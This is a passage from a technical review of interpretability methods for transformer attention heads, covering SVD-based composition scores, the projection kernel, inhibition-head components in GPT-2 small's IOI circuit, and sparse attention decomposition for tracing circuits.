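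Cho and colleagues warn that high scores don't prove that the directions mean anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. The 0.143 baseline doesn't address this problem, because it is the score for random guesses about a direction. Running the same pipeline on random directions from each head would show whether they also score well.

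As a separate check, Cho and colleagues deleted the second query-key component of the holiday head. This weakened the attention from a later "pumpkin" to "Halloween", which was strong in the original model. They suggest that the head turns an ordinary pumpkin into a Halloween pumpkin, but the test measured only attention, not the head's output or its effect on the rest of the model.

They also tried to measure how similar two heads are by comparing their top query-key components. They defined the distance between heads as the Frobenius norm of σ q k^T - σ' q' k'^T, which doesn't depend on the signs chosen for the singular vectors. Heads that were closer by this measure had slightly more similar attention patterns. The weak link suggests that you can't learn much about a whole head from one component, although it may also be weak because heads in different layers receive different inputs.

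### Labels that predict the effect of an edit

The best test of labels so far comes from CLIP, an image model that maps images and text to the same space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) labelled components of W_OV in CLIP's last four layers. The shared space let them compare a writing direction with phrases instead of single tokens. One component in the last layer matches "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another, three layers earlier, matches "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

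Listing only the phrases closest to a singular vector gave coherent labels, but these reconstructed the vector poorly, and adding more phrases barely helped. Choosing phrases to minimise the reconstruction error gave accurate but incoherent lists. Gentile and colleagues compromise by choosing each phrase for its match to the unexplained part of the vector plus its similarity to the phrases already chosen. They then had a language model rate the lists for coherence. High ratings are weak evidence that a component has one meaning, because the method favours phrases that are similar to each other.

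The editing test avoids this circularity. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick out the components whose labels described backgrounds, and set their singular values to zero:

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| random components deleted | 72.0% | 45.1% |
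| whole heads deleted, chosen from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| components labelled as background deleted | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Deleting the same number of random components made the model slightly worse, so the labels contained useful information. The advantage over deleting whole heads is small, which suggests that much of the background information is in heads that do little else. Other edits achieved less. Strengthening task-relevant components raised accuracy by a point or less on three datasets, and suppressing components labelled as violent or sexual barely changed which images and captions the model retrieved for unsafe queries.

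## Can weights alone show that one head feeds another?

Weights can narrow down which heads might feed which, but they can't show that a link matters on real text. Nearly every pair of heads overlaps a little, so the main difficulty is deciding how large the product of their matrices must be to suggest a meaningful link.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues defined one score for each kind of composition. With head 1 in the earlier layer, head 2 in the later one, and Frobenius norms throughout, they are:

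- Query: ‖W_QK(2)^T W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)
- Key: ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)
- Value: ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

The first two scores differ only by a transpose. In both, the numerator is the typical size of what head 1 adds to head 2's attention scores, if the vectors on both sides are random with no preferred direction. For value composition, the numerator is the typical length of what the two heads write when they act in sequence. The denominator cancels the effect of each head's overall strength, so doubling either head's weights leaves the score unchanged, and a head that writes almost nothing can still score highly.

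To see what the score responds to, let σ_i be the singular values of head 2's matrix and v_i its reading directions. (For query composition, these are the directions that W_QK reads at the attending position.) Let τ_j be the singular values of W_OV(1) and u_j its writing directions. Then

score² = Σ_ij p_i q_j (v_i · u_j)², with p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² and q_j = τ_j² / Στ²

The dot product v_i · u_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The weights p_i q_j sum to 1, so in GPT-2 small the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines, and the strongest components get the most weight.

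Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768. A weighted average of these squared cosines has the same expected value, whatever the weights, so unrelated heads score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimate a baseline of this kind from random matrices of the same shape and subtract it.

The maximum score depends on the singular values. If both heads have flat spectra, with 64 equal singular values, every weight is 1/4,096. The squared cosines sum to at most 64, which happens when head 2 reads from exactly the subspace that head 1 writes to, so the score can't exceed √(64/4,096) = 1/√64 = 0.125. A score near 1 requires each head to have one dominant component and the two dominant directions to line up.

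### The 2021 diagram measured something else

The composition diagram that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 didn't show this score. They had written a library for products of thin matrices, and it saved work by moving factors from one end of a product to the other. This is valid for traces and non-zero eigenvalues but not for Frobenius norms. For key composition, the intended numerator was

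‖W_Q(2)^T W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1)‖

and the library computed one of these instead:

‖W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1) W_Q(2)^T‖ or ‖W_V(1) W_Q(2)^T W_K(2) W_O(1)‖

The difference is easy to see in heads with a single inner dimension. Suppose head 1 reads along v and writes along u, and head 2 reads along q at the attending position and along k at the attended one, where all four are unit vectors. The correct key composition score is |k · u|, which is large if head 2's key reads what head 1 wrote. The mistaken numerator is |k · u| |v · q|. Its extra factor, |v · q|, is large only if head 2's query reads the direction that head 1 reads, so the numerator is zero when v and q are perpendicular, however well the heads compose.

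Induction heads meet this extra requirement because they match the current token against the previous-token head's copy of an earlier token. The mistaken measure therefore picked out induction heads and filtered out other composition. The measure also depends on the arbitrary coordinates inside one of the heads, so two sets of weights that compute the same function could produce different diagrams.

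The original diagram showed significant composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The correction kept that link, and its main addition was that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model contained more composition than they had thought. The error didn't affect their separate finding that value composition contributed little to the model's predictions, because that finding came from running the model.

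### A common ceiling

Even when computed correctly, the score is hard to compare between pairs of heads with different spectra. Two steep heads, each with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, score about 0.19 if their strongest directions have a cosine of only 0.3 (73 degrees apart) and everything else is random. Two flat heads, each with 64 equal singular values, score only 0.125 even though they share all 64 dimensions.

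Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed dividing by a tighter bound:

‖W(2) W_OV(1)‖ / √(Σ_i σ_i² τ_i²)

W(2) stands for whichever of head 2's matrices the route uses, and both lists of singular values run from largest to smallest. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could reach if we rotated one head freely relative to the other. A unit vector's squared cosines with a set of perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so each component of one head has a limited total overlap with the components of the other. The numerator is therefore largest when the strongest component of one head lines up with the strongest of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

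A pair now scores 1 only if the two heads use the same directions in the same order of importance. The flat pair scores 1 and the steep pair about 0.3, which reverses their ranking. But the new denominator makes the chance level depend on the spectra:

| | Two flat heads | Two steep heads |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score, by chance | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Composition score, maximum | 0.125 | 0.615 |
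| Turner and Strand's version, by chance | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Turner and Strand's version, maximum | 1 | 1 |

A value of 0.29 is unremarkable for flat heads but far above chance for steep ones. Comparing pairs fairly requires both the chance level and the maximum.

### Noise in GPT-2 small

The composition score is noisier in a real language model than in a two-layer one. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored every pair of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small and kept the top 20 pairs each for queries, keys and values, 60 links in total. They also labelled 36 of the 144 heads by function. Most labels came from the IOI circuit, and the rest were for additional previous-token and induction heads that they identified from attention to repeated random tokens.

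Only 3 of the 60 links joined two labelled heads, and random pairs would give about 4. Many links ran from the first few layers to the last. None ran from inhibition head 8.10 to the name movers' queries, although path patching had shown that this route matters for the IOI task.

Steep spectra may explain some of the noise. For two unrelated flat heads, the score averages over so many cosines that it almost never differs from 0.036 by more than 0.001. For the steep pair, one cosine has 38% of the weight, and about 5% of unrelated pairs would score above 0.052. With thousands of pairs to rank, some steep heads will reach the top by chance. In the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, between 10 and 100 of the 4,096 terms usually made up most of the squared score.

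Folding layer normalisation into the weights also changes the results a lot, even though it leaves the model's output unchanged. When Yamagiwa and colleagues did this, only 16 of the 60 top links stayed on the list, including 1 of the 20 query links. None of the 60 top links in the new list joined two labelled heads. This is worrying because the folded weights better describe what a head reads.

### Comparing subspaces instead

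Yamagiwa and colleagues propose ignoring singular values and measuring only how much two subspaces overlap. For query composition, these are the subspace head 1 can write to (the column space of W_O) and the subspace head 2's query can read from (the row space of W_Q).

Principal angles describe how two subspaces sit relative to each other. The first, θ_1, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θ_64. To compute them, take a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first subspace, and a similar matrix U' for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U^T U'. The projection kernel adds up their squares:

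PK = Σ_k cos² θ_k = ‖U^T U'‖²

Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero. If one is tilted 60 degrees from the other, the projection kernel is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. In GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide. If the subspaces share 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10, so we can read it roughly as the number of shared dimensions.

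In terms of singular vectors, the projection kernel (PK) is Σ_ij (v_i · u_j)², which is the sum in the squared composition score without the singular-value weights. If both spectra are flat, the composition score equals √(PK) / 64. For other spectra, PK equals (64 × C)², where C is the composition score of the two projection matrices, which have flat spectra.

The measure doesn't depend on the coordinates inside either head. It also suits rotary models, because queries and keys read the same subspaces at every distance. We therefore don't have to choose a distance, as we would for the query and key composition scores. Folding in layer normalisation could change the measure, but 57 of the top 60 links in GPT-2 small stayed the same.

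### What counts as a large overlap

On average, a random unit vector in 768 dimensions has 64/768 of its squared length in a given 64-dimensional subspace. Adding this up over 64 perpendicular directions gives a chance level of 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the standard deviation, which is only about 0.11.

Trained heads easily exceed this level. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, such as queries with queries, the average was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. Scoring higher than random subspaces is therefore weak evidence that two particular heads are connected, and Yamagiwa and colleagues advise against using the random distribution for significance tests.

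The comparison is more useful for whole groups of pairs. Overlaps between one head's output weights and a later head's query, key or value weights differed strongly from the random distribution. Overlaps between an earlier head's value weights and a later head's output weights differed much less. Heads can communicate through the first kind of overlap but not the second, so training does seem to have shaped the communication routes.

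### Results on three models

The projection kernel and the composition score rank head pairs in GPT-2 small mostly alike, with rank correlations across all pairs of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to -0.25, -0.11 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection, which includes pairs that rank high on only one measure. Still, the heads at the top of the list differ depending on the measure used.

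In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel for keys was high for only two pairs of heads, each linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of those pairs and relatively high for many others. In GPT-2 small, 18 of the projection kernel's top 60 links joined two labelled heads, compared with 3 for the composition score.

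To test this more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how early the labelled heads appear as one goes down each ranking of pairs. They summarised this as the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would get roughly the share of heads that have labels. These are averages over queries, keys and values:

| Model | Share of heads labelled | Composition score | Simplified score | Projection kernel |
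|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.11 | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.12 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.251 |

The simplified score keeps the singular values but uses only the two adjacent matrices, such as W_Q(2) W_O(1), and leaves out W_K(2) and W_V(1). It accounts for about two thirds of the projection kernel's advantage in BLOOM, half in Qwen2 and under a third in GPT-2 small. So part of the advantage comes from dropping each head's other matrix rather than from discarding singular values. But the simplified score depends on each head's internal coordinates, so the projection kernel is the safer choice.

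The projection kernel is weakest for values. In each of the three models, at least one other measure beat it on that route. In GPT-2 small it scored 0.289, only slightly better than a random ranking.

A more basic weakness of this test is that it checks whether the linked heads have labels, not whether the links are real. Most of the IOI circuit's heads are in the later layers, so a measure can do well just by favouring those layers. Linear CKA, a general measure of how similar two matrices are, produced a dense set of late-layer links in GPT-2 small. Of its top 60 links, 22 joined two labelled heads, more than with the projection kernel.

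Checking individual links against the IOI circuit is more informative, and the results are mixed:

| Route in the circuit | Among the projection kernel's top 20 for that route? |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads to keys of induction heads | yes, including links from 4.11 |
| Inhibition heads to queries of name movers | yes, from 8.10 to 9.6 and to backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads to values of inhibition heads | no |

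The only value link between two labelled heads ran from head 10.0 to head 11.3, a link that isn't part of the circuit. The missing value links carry the information about which name to avoid, so someone working from this list alone would miss a central step in the task. There are no results for models with more than a billion parameters.

### A hub that may do very little

Head 4.7 stood out in the projection kernel's diagram for GPT-2 small. To look for hubs, Yamagiwa and colleagues matched each earlier head's output with the later head that overlaps it most, then added up the overlaps for each later head. Head 4.7 had the highest total for values. They then matched what each later head reads with the earlier head whose output overlaps it most, and added up the overlaps for each earlier head. Head 4.7 ranked first for keys and third for both queries and values. Its values thus read directions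 that many earlier heads write, and many later heads read the directions it writes.

They describe head 4.7 as an identity head, meaning that each token attends to itself. The label is only roughly accurate, since on repeated random tokens the head put 36% of its attention on the current token, compared with 97% for head 0.3. Two similar hubs in BLOOM-560M, heads 5.2 and 6.3, put 49% and 64% of their attention on the current token.

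The purpose of such a hub is unclear. A head that copies a token's vector back to the same position relays information that the residual stream already carries, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge. The head could instead be removing that information. The projection kernel squares every cosine, so it can't distinguish a head that strengthens what earlier heads wrote from one that erases it. The signs of the eigenvalues of W_OV would help distinguish the two, and deleting the head would show whether later heads depend on it.

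### What the singular values were for

Discarding singular values makes the projection kernel stable, but it also gives a head's weakest direction as much weight as its strongest. Suppose the two steep heads share 20 of their weakest directions and are otherwise unrelated. The projection kernel is then about 23, more than four times the chance level, while the composition score is 0.042, barely above chance. Staats and colleagues found that removing the largest singular values from query, key and value matrices did the most damage, so a measure that ignores singular values loses useful information.

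The composition score's weights aren't fully reliable either because, like the best low-rank approximation, they don't depend on the inputs that head 1 receives. Replacing them with the amount that head 1 actually writes along each direction would fix this, but it requires running the model.

The projection kernel is least suited to heads that communicate through a single direction. If the two steep heads share only their strongest direction, the composition score is 0.61, almost the maximum, but the projection kernel rises only from 5.3 to 6.2, which is below the average for same-type weights in GPT-2 small.

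## Do heads communicate through one or two directions?

The whole-head composition score can also miss links that run through only one or two directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that some well-known links in GPT-2 small are like this. They split the earlier head into its SVD components and scored each one separately. One or two components stood out for query and value composition, and pushing along those directions changed which word a later head attended to. No component stood out for key composition. Most of the evidence comes from one small model and two closely related tasks.

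### Why splitting a head helps

Let the earlier head's output-value matrix be Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T, and let W_2 be the matrix the later head reads with: W_QK^T for queries, W_QK for keys or W_OV for values. The Frobenius norm of a rank-one matrix is the product of its two vectors' lengths, so component i has the composition score

s_i = ‖W_2 σ_i u_i v_i^T‖ / (‖W_2‖ ‖σ_i u_i v_i^T‖) = |W_2 u_i| / ‖W_2‖

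The singular value cancels. The score depends on the direction in which a component writes, but not on how strongly it writes.

Because the v_i are perpendicular, the squared norm of the whole product W_2 W_OV(1) is Σ_i σ_i² |W_2 u_i|². Dividing by the squared norms of the two matrices gives

whole-head score² = Σ_i q_i s_i², with q_i = σ_i² / Σσ²

So the squared whole-head score is a weighted average of the squared component scores. Suppose a head has 64 components with equal singular values, and one component scores 0.30 while the other 63 score 0.03. The average of the squares is (0.09 + 63 × 0.0009)/64, or 0.0023, so the whole-head score is the square root of that, 0.048. Unrelated heads score about 0.036, so the whole-head score is barely above that baseline even though one component scores ten times as high as the others.

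A component score also depends on the later head. The score can't exceed W_2's largest singular value divided by its Frobenius norm, which is 0.125 if W_2 has 64 equal singular values. A score of 0.30 requires the later head to have at least 9% of its squared Frobenius norm in one component. Comparing the components of one head with each other, as Merullo and colleagues mostly did, is therefore safer than comparing scores across different later heads.

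### Which components stand out

They chose one known link for each kind of composition, using the IOI circuit for guidance. Whole-head scores did not reliably rank these pairs above pairs with a random head. The component scores were much clearer for two of the three links:

| Route | Earlier head | Later head | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | name mover 9.9 | one each: 7.9.6, 8.6.2, 8.10.1 |
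| Values | duplicate-token head 3.0 | inhibition heads | two: 3.0.1, 3.0.2 |
| Keys | previous-token head 4.11 | induction head 5.5 | none |

The last number in a label is the component's rank by singular value, counted from zero, so 8.6.2 has the third-largest singular value in head 8.6. Its score with head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the head's components.

Chance produces the largest outliers when the later head reads only one direction. Even then, an outlier this large would appear among 64 randomly oriented components in only about 1% of heads. That is convincing evidence for a link that path patching had already found, but anyone searching thousands of head pairs for outliers this large could expect some false positives.

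Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats to see what information the duplicate-token components carry. The two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found similar links with a different decomposition. One component of head 3.0, labelled "duplicate name", strongly activates two components of head 8.6's value matrix. Three components of 8.6's output then activate the queries of name mover 9.6. This method uses more components than the stream has dimensions, so finding three doesn't contradict the SVD result of a single component.

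### Deleting a component

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and -1 if it all goes to the other. The unedited model averages about 0.7.

To remove one component of an inhibition head's W_OV, they set its singular value to zero, split the edited matrix back into W_O and W_V, and ran the model. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

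These effects are modest, but each edit left the other inhibition heads intact. A harsher test kept only one component in every inhibition head. The inhibition score was about 0.3 when the best-composing components were kept, but 0.04 when the components with the largest singular values were kept. The composition score is therefore much better than the singular value at picking out the directions that matter here.

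The same test shows that one direction per head isn't enough, since more than half of the inhibition score disappeared. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues learned for this task also kept several directions in the inhibition heads. Some of the loss may come from the weaker of the inhibition heads' two signals, which represents the name itself. One direction can distinguish the first position from the second, but it probably couldn't identify every possible name.

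### Switching the name

Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's entire output with αu, a multiple of one component's writing direction. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. The replacement bypasses the head's attention, so the head can't pass on any information about the names.

Component 8.10.1 encodes a name's position rather than its identity. Negative values of α made head 9.9 avoid the first name and positive values made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The same value of α therefore helped in half the sentences and hurt in the other half.

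The algebra of query composition shows what this requires. Let x_1 and x_2 be the vectors at the two names. Leaving out normalisation and the layers in between, adding αu at the last word changes the difference between head 9.9's scores for the two names by

α u^T W_QK (x_1 - x_2)

One value of α can favour the same position in every sentence only if x_1 and x_2 differ consistently along the direction W_QK^T u. Each name's vector must therefore already contain some marker of whether the name came first or second, and the inhibition head's output specifies which marker to avoid.

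Components from random heads did not switch the name. Neither did component 8.3.0, which composes strongly with head 9.9 and affects its attention, but not by position. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 of the duplicate-token head span a plane. Adding a vector from that plane to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, also changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

Makelov and colleagues had warned that such experiments can create an illusion, because a patched direction may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition directions between nearly identical sentences and measured the effect on the model's answer:

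| Patched | Reduction in the logit gap between the names | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| baseline from Makelov and colleagues | -8% | 0% |
| inhibition components | 97.5% | 35% |
| direction optimised for this task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The inhibition components clearly affect the output, almost as much as a direction trained for the purpose. But this doesn't rule out the illusion, since an illusory direction also has a large effect when patched. The deletion results are better evidence, because removing a pathway that the model doesn't use should change little. It also helps that the directions came from the weights rather than from a search for whatever changed the answer.

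### An index for lists

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues built a "laundry list" task to study this. One sentence names some objects to buy, a second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing object. Changing the order prevents induction heads from solving the task by continuing a repeated sequence. The dataset has 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects.

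GPT-2 small gets 64% right with three objects and does worse as the list grows. It is strongly biased towards the last object. Merullo and colleagues could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object by scaling a single inhibition component, but they could not reliably move it to the objects in between.

We would expect this from one direction. Suppose b_j is the amount of the order marker in object j's vector. Adding αu adds αb_j to that object's score. A large positive α selects the object with the highest b_j, and a large negative α selects the one with the lowest. An object in the middle can be selected only if the original scores already favour it.

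Merullo and colleagues therefore varied components 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 together. They tried 21 strengths for each, from -100 to 100, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object received the most attention from head 9.9. In the resulting three-dimensional space, the first and last objects each had a region, and each added object had a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

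With three components, each object has a marker b_j made of three numbers, and a strong setting z selects the object with the largest z · b_j. The extra dimensions allow middle objects to be selected, but they don't prevent crowding. If the markers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and z is a unit vector pointing at one of them, that object's z · b_j exceeds its nearest neighbour's by 1.5 when there are three objects, but by only 0.19 when there are ten. A small error in z can then select the wrong object. Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's failures on long lists to this kind of crowding, together with the model's inability to move around the space accurately.

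To test this, they set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object's position. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The gains shrank as lists grew longer.

The intervention uses the position of the right answer, so it can't be used to solve new prompts. It shows that head 9.9 and later layers can use a better index than the model normally supplies. It is weaker evidence that crowding caused the original errors, because pointing the model at the right answer should help whatever the cause. The shrinking wedges support the crowding explanation more directly.

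### The missing outlier in key composition

No component of previous-token head 4.11 stands out in its score with the keys of induction head 5.5, but the two heads may still be linked. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ran GPT-2 small on 100 IOI prompts and traced each head's inputs backwards, holding the attention weights fixed. Previous-token heads appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. Inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries in every case, with a median rank of 1.

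Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found the same link through the keys using whole-head scores computed from the weights alone. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks first among all writers to each induction head's keys.

The two links probably differ because they carry different amounts of information. An inhibition head can indicate "first" or "second" with one number, but a previous-token head needs many directions to indicate which of 50,000 tokens came before. If most of a head's components contribute to a link, averaging over all of them doesn't dilute the signal, so the whole-head score works well. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* allows for links that use several directions by comparing ten from each head, instead of one, in a small induction model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak evidence that different heads spread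 previous-token behaviour over distinct subspaces.

The link could also be narrow without lining up with a singular vector. Suppose head 5.5 read a single direction that was an equal mixture of 16 of head 4.11's writing directions. Each of the 16 would score only a quarter as much as the mixture, so none would stand out. We could check this by putting the 64 writing directions in the columns of a matrix U and finding the largest singular value of W_2 U. Dividing this by ‖W_2‖ gives the highest score of any direction that the earlier head can write.

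### Searching for unknown links

Merullo and colleagues also tried to find circuits without running the model. Starting from component 7.9.6, they scored the heads that might write to it or read from it. Heads from the IOI circuit stood out more clearly than they did with whole-head scores. But the researchers judged this from the plots by eye, and they needed knowledge of the circuit to choose the starting point.

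They then looked for other components that compose strongly with the queries of head 9.9, and found 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. None of these comes from a head in the IOI circuit, yet 8.3.0 has a higher score than the best component of any other head, including the inhibition heads.

The function of component 8.3.0 is much less clear than its score might suggest. Removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it put about 35% of its attention on a suitable noun, compared with 5% on an unsuitable one. When Merullo and colleagues added -1,000 times the component's writing direction to the residual stream, head 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had attended to rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the results were inconsistent across examples. The head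 with the highest score was therefore worth studying but didn't matter for this task. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* starts instead from the attention scores on a particular prompt.

### Beyond GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160m. They used path patching to find an inhibition head, 6.6, that feeds name mover head 9.5. One component of head 6.6, called 6.6.2, dominates the signal it sends. Induction head 4.11 composes strongly with this component through values. Adding the fully trained component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

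Merullo and colleagues say they can't calculate query and key scores for models with rotary encoding, which include most newer models. One could score each distance between tokens separately, but a component might then stand out at one distance and not at another.

Larger models (OPT and Pythia, with up to 6.9 billion parameters) also get worse at the laundry list task as lists grow, although more slowly. Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether these models use the same mechanism, and no one seems to have computed their component scores for a model with billions of parameters yet.

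The closest large-scale work on weights is the map by Wang, which covers seven models up to Pythia-6.9B but scores whole heads. To test shared directions, Wang pooled the reading and writing matrices of all heads with the embeddings and found the ten directions they use most. He then deleted the two of these most closely tied to position from the residual stream at every layer. In six models, this removed 82% to 96% of the benefit the model gets from seeing a sequence repeated. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

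But the deletion was far from selective. It raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats per token in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives an error of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models could barely predict text, and their loss of induction is weak evidence for a dedicated channel.

Experiments on activations give better evidence that larger models use an index like the one in GPT-2 small. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". He measured how the stream at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding that average to a question about a new list of four facts often made the model answer with the fact at the corresponding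 position:

| Model | Chosen fact given as the answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and later positions were close together, much as in the laundry list. Zhou calls the space of positions low-rank, but the differences between four positions can span at most three dimensions in any case. The experiment also doesn't show which heads write the index.

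Larger models have other ways to find an item when the index has to cover many items. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the word in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer.

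Finding the relevant directions may also be harder in these models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia and Falcon3 models select between values that hold in different contexts, such as the colour of something in a painting and in reality. A subspace of at most four dimensions gave full control over which value was selected, but it had to be learned from the models' activations. Directions built by hand did no better than random ones.

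Even on the IOI task, the circuit in GPT-2 small may not be typical. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion active parameters differ from one another in which heads carry the signal and in the kind of attention pattern those heads have.

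## Why would singular vectors line up with a model's features?

Merullo, Ahmad, Pan and their colleagues all used singular vectors to look for features, the directions in the residual stream that represent properties a model uses. The algebra doesn't guarantee that this will work, because singular vectors are orthogonal and a model has no obvious reason to store its concepts in orthogonal directions. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University, with several co-authors, have tried to explain why it often seems to work. They showed that attention scores in GPT-2 small usually come from a few components of W_QK, built circuit-tracing methods on this observation, and then proposed a theory. The theory does well in a toy model, but the evidence from real language models is indirect.

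### Scores with a few large terms

The SVD of W_QK splits an attention score into one term per component:

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

The sum has 64 terms in GPT-2 small, and it is sparse if a few of them account for the total. Sparsity depends on the inputs as well as the weights. A head with 64 equal singular values can produce a score with one large term, and which terms are large can differ between pairs of tokens.

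*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) treats the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a score of 20 is the sum of 12, 9, 3, 2, 1, -1, -2 and -4. The last six terms add up to -1, so they are noise, and the signal is 12 and 9. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often 2 or 3, for both IOI sentences and ordinary text.

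The number of components each head uses also fits what the head does. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one. Inhibition head 8.6 uses the same six or so whenever it attends strongly to a token, and a different small set when it doesn't. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as we'd expect of a head that has to check whether two tokens match in every respect.

Small counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because negative terms cancel many of the positive ones. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution and their total was one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or so would be enough to reach the total. At three standard deviations, it would take about the largest 15. A count of 2 or 3 is therefore good evidence of sparsity only when the score is large compared with its typical terms.

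### Tracing a circuit through the components

Franco and Crovella used the signal terms to work backwards through the model:

1. Start with a head that puts more than half its attention on one source token, and find its signal components.
2. For each earlier head, take what it wrote at the attending token and add up √σ_k (u_k · output) over those components. Do the same at the source token with v_k. The square root splits each singular value equally between the two tokens.
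3. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
4. Repeat from each of these heads that also puts more than half its attention on one token, unless that is the first token of the text.

Unlike path patching, this method takes one run of the model per prompt and needs no altered sentences. It also differs from the composition scores of Merullo and colleagues in that the relevant components can change with the input.

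Franco and Crovella traced from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts, and the most frequent links connected 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the known circuit that such a trace could reach, for a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.52. The known circuit is incomplete, so some of the other ten heads may belong in it. When Franco and Crovella traced with the whole residual stream instead of the signal components, they missed most of the known heads.

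They then edited individual links by removing what an earlier head had written along the signal directions, or by adding it a second time. Removal usually reduced the model's preference for the right name and addition usually increased it, even though the edits typically changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1%. But removing some of the links into name mover 9.6 improved the model's answers, even though it lowered that head's attention as expected. The method also ignores negative terms, which seem to help determine when a head does not attend.

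### Relative attention

Softmax compares scores, so a large score attracts no attention if every other token has one too. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella therefore switched from scores to relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other m - 1 source tokens:

relative attention(j) = score(j) - (1/(m - 1)) Σ_(i≠j) score(i)

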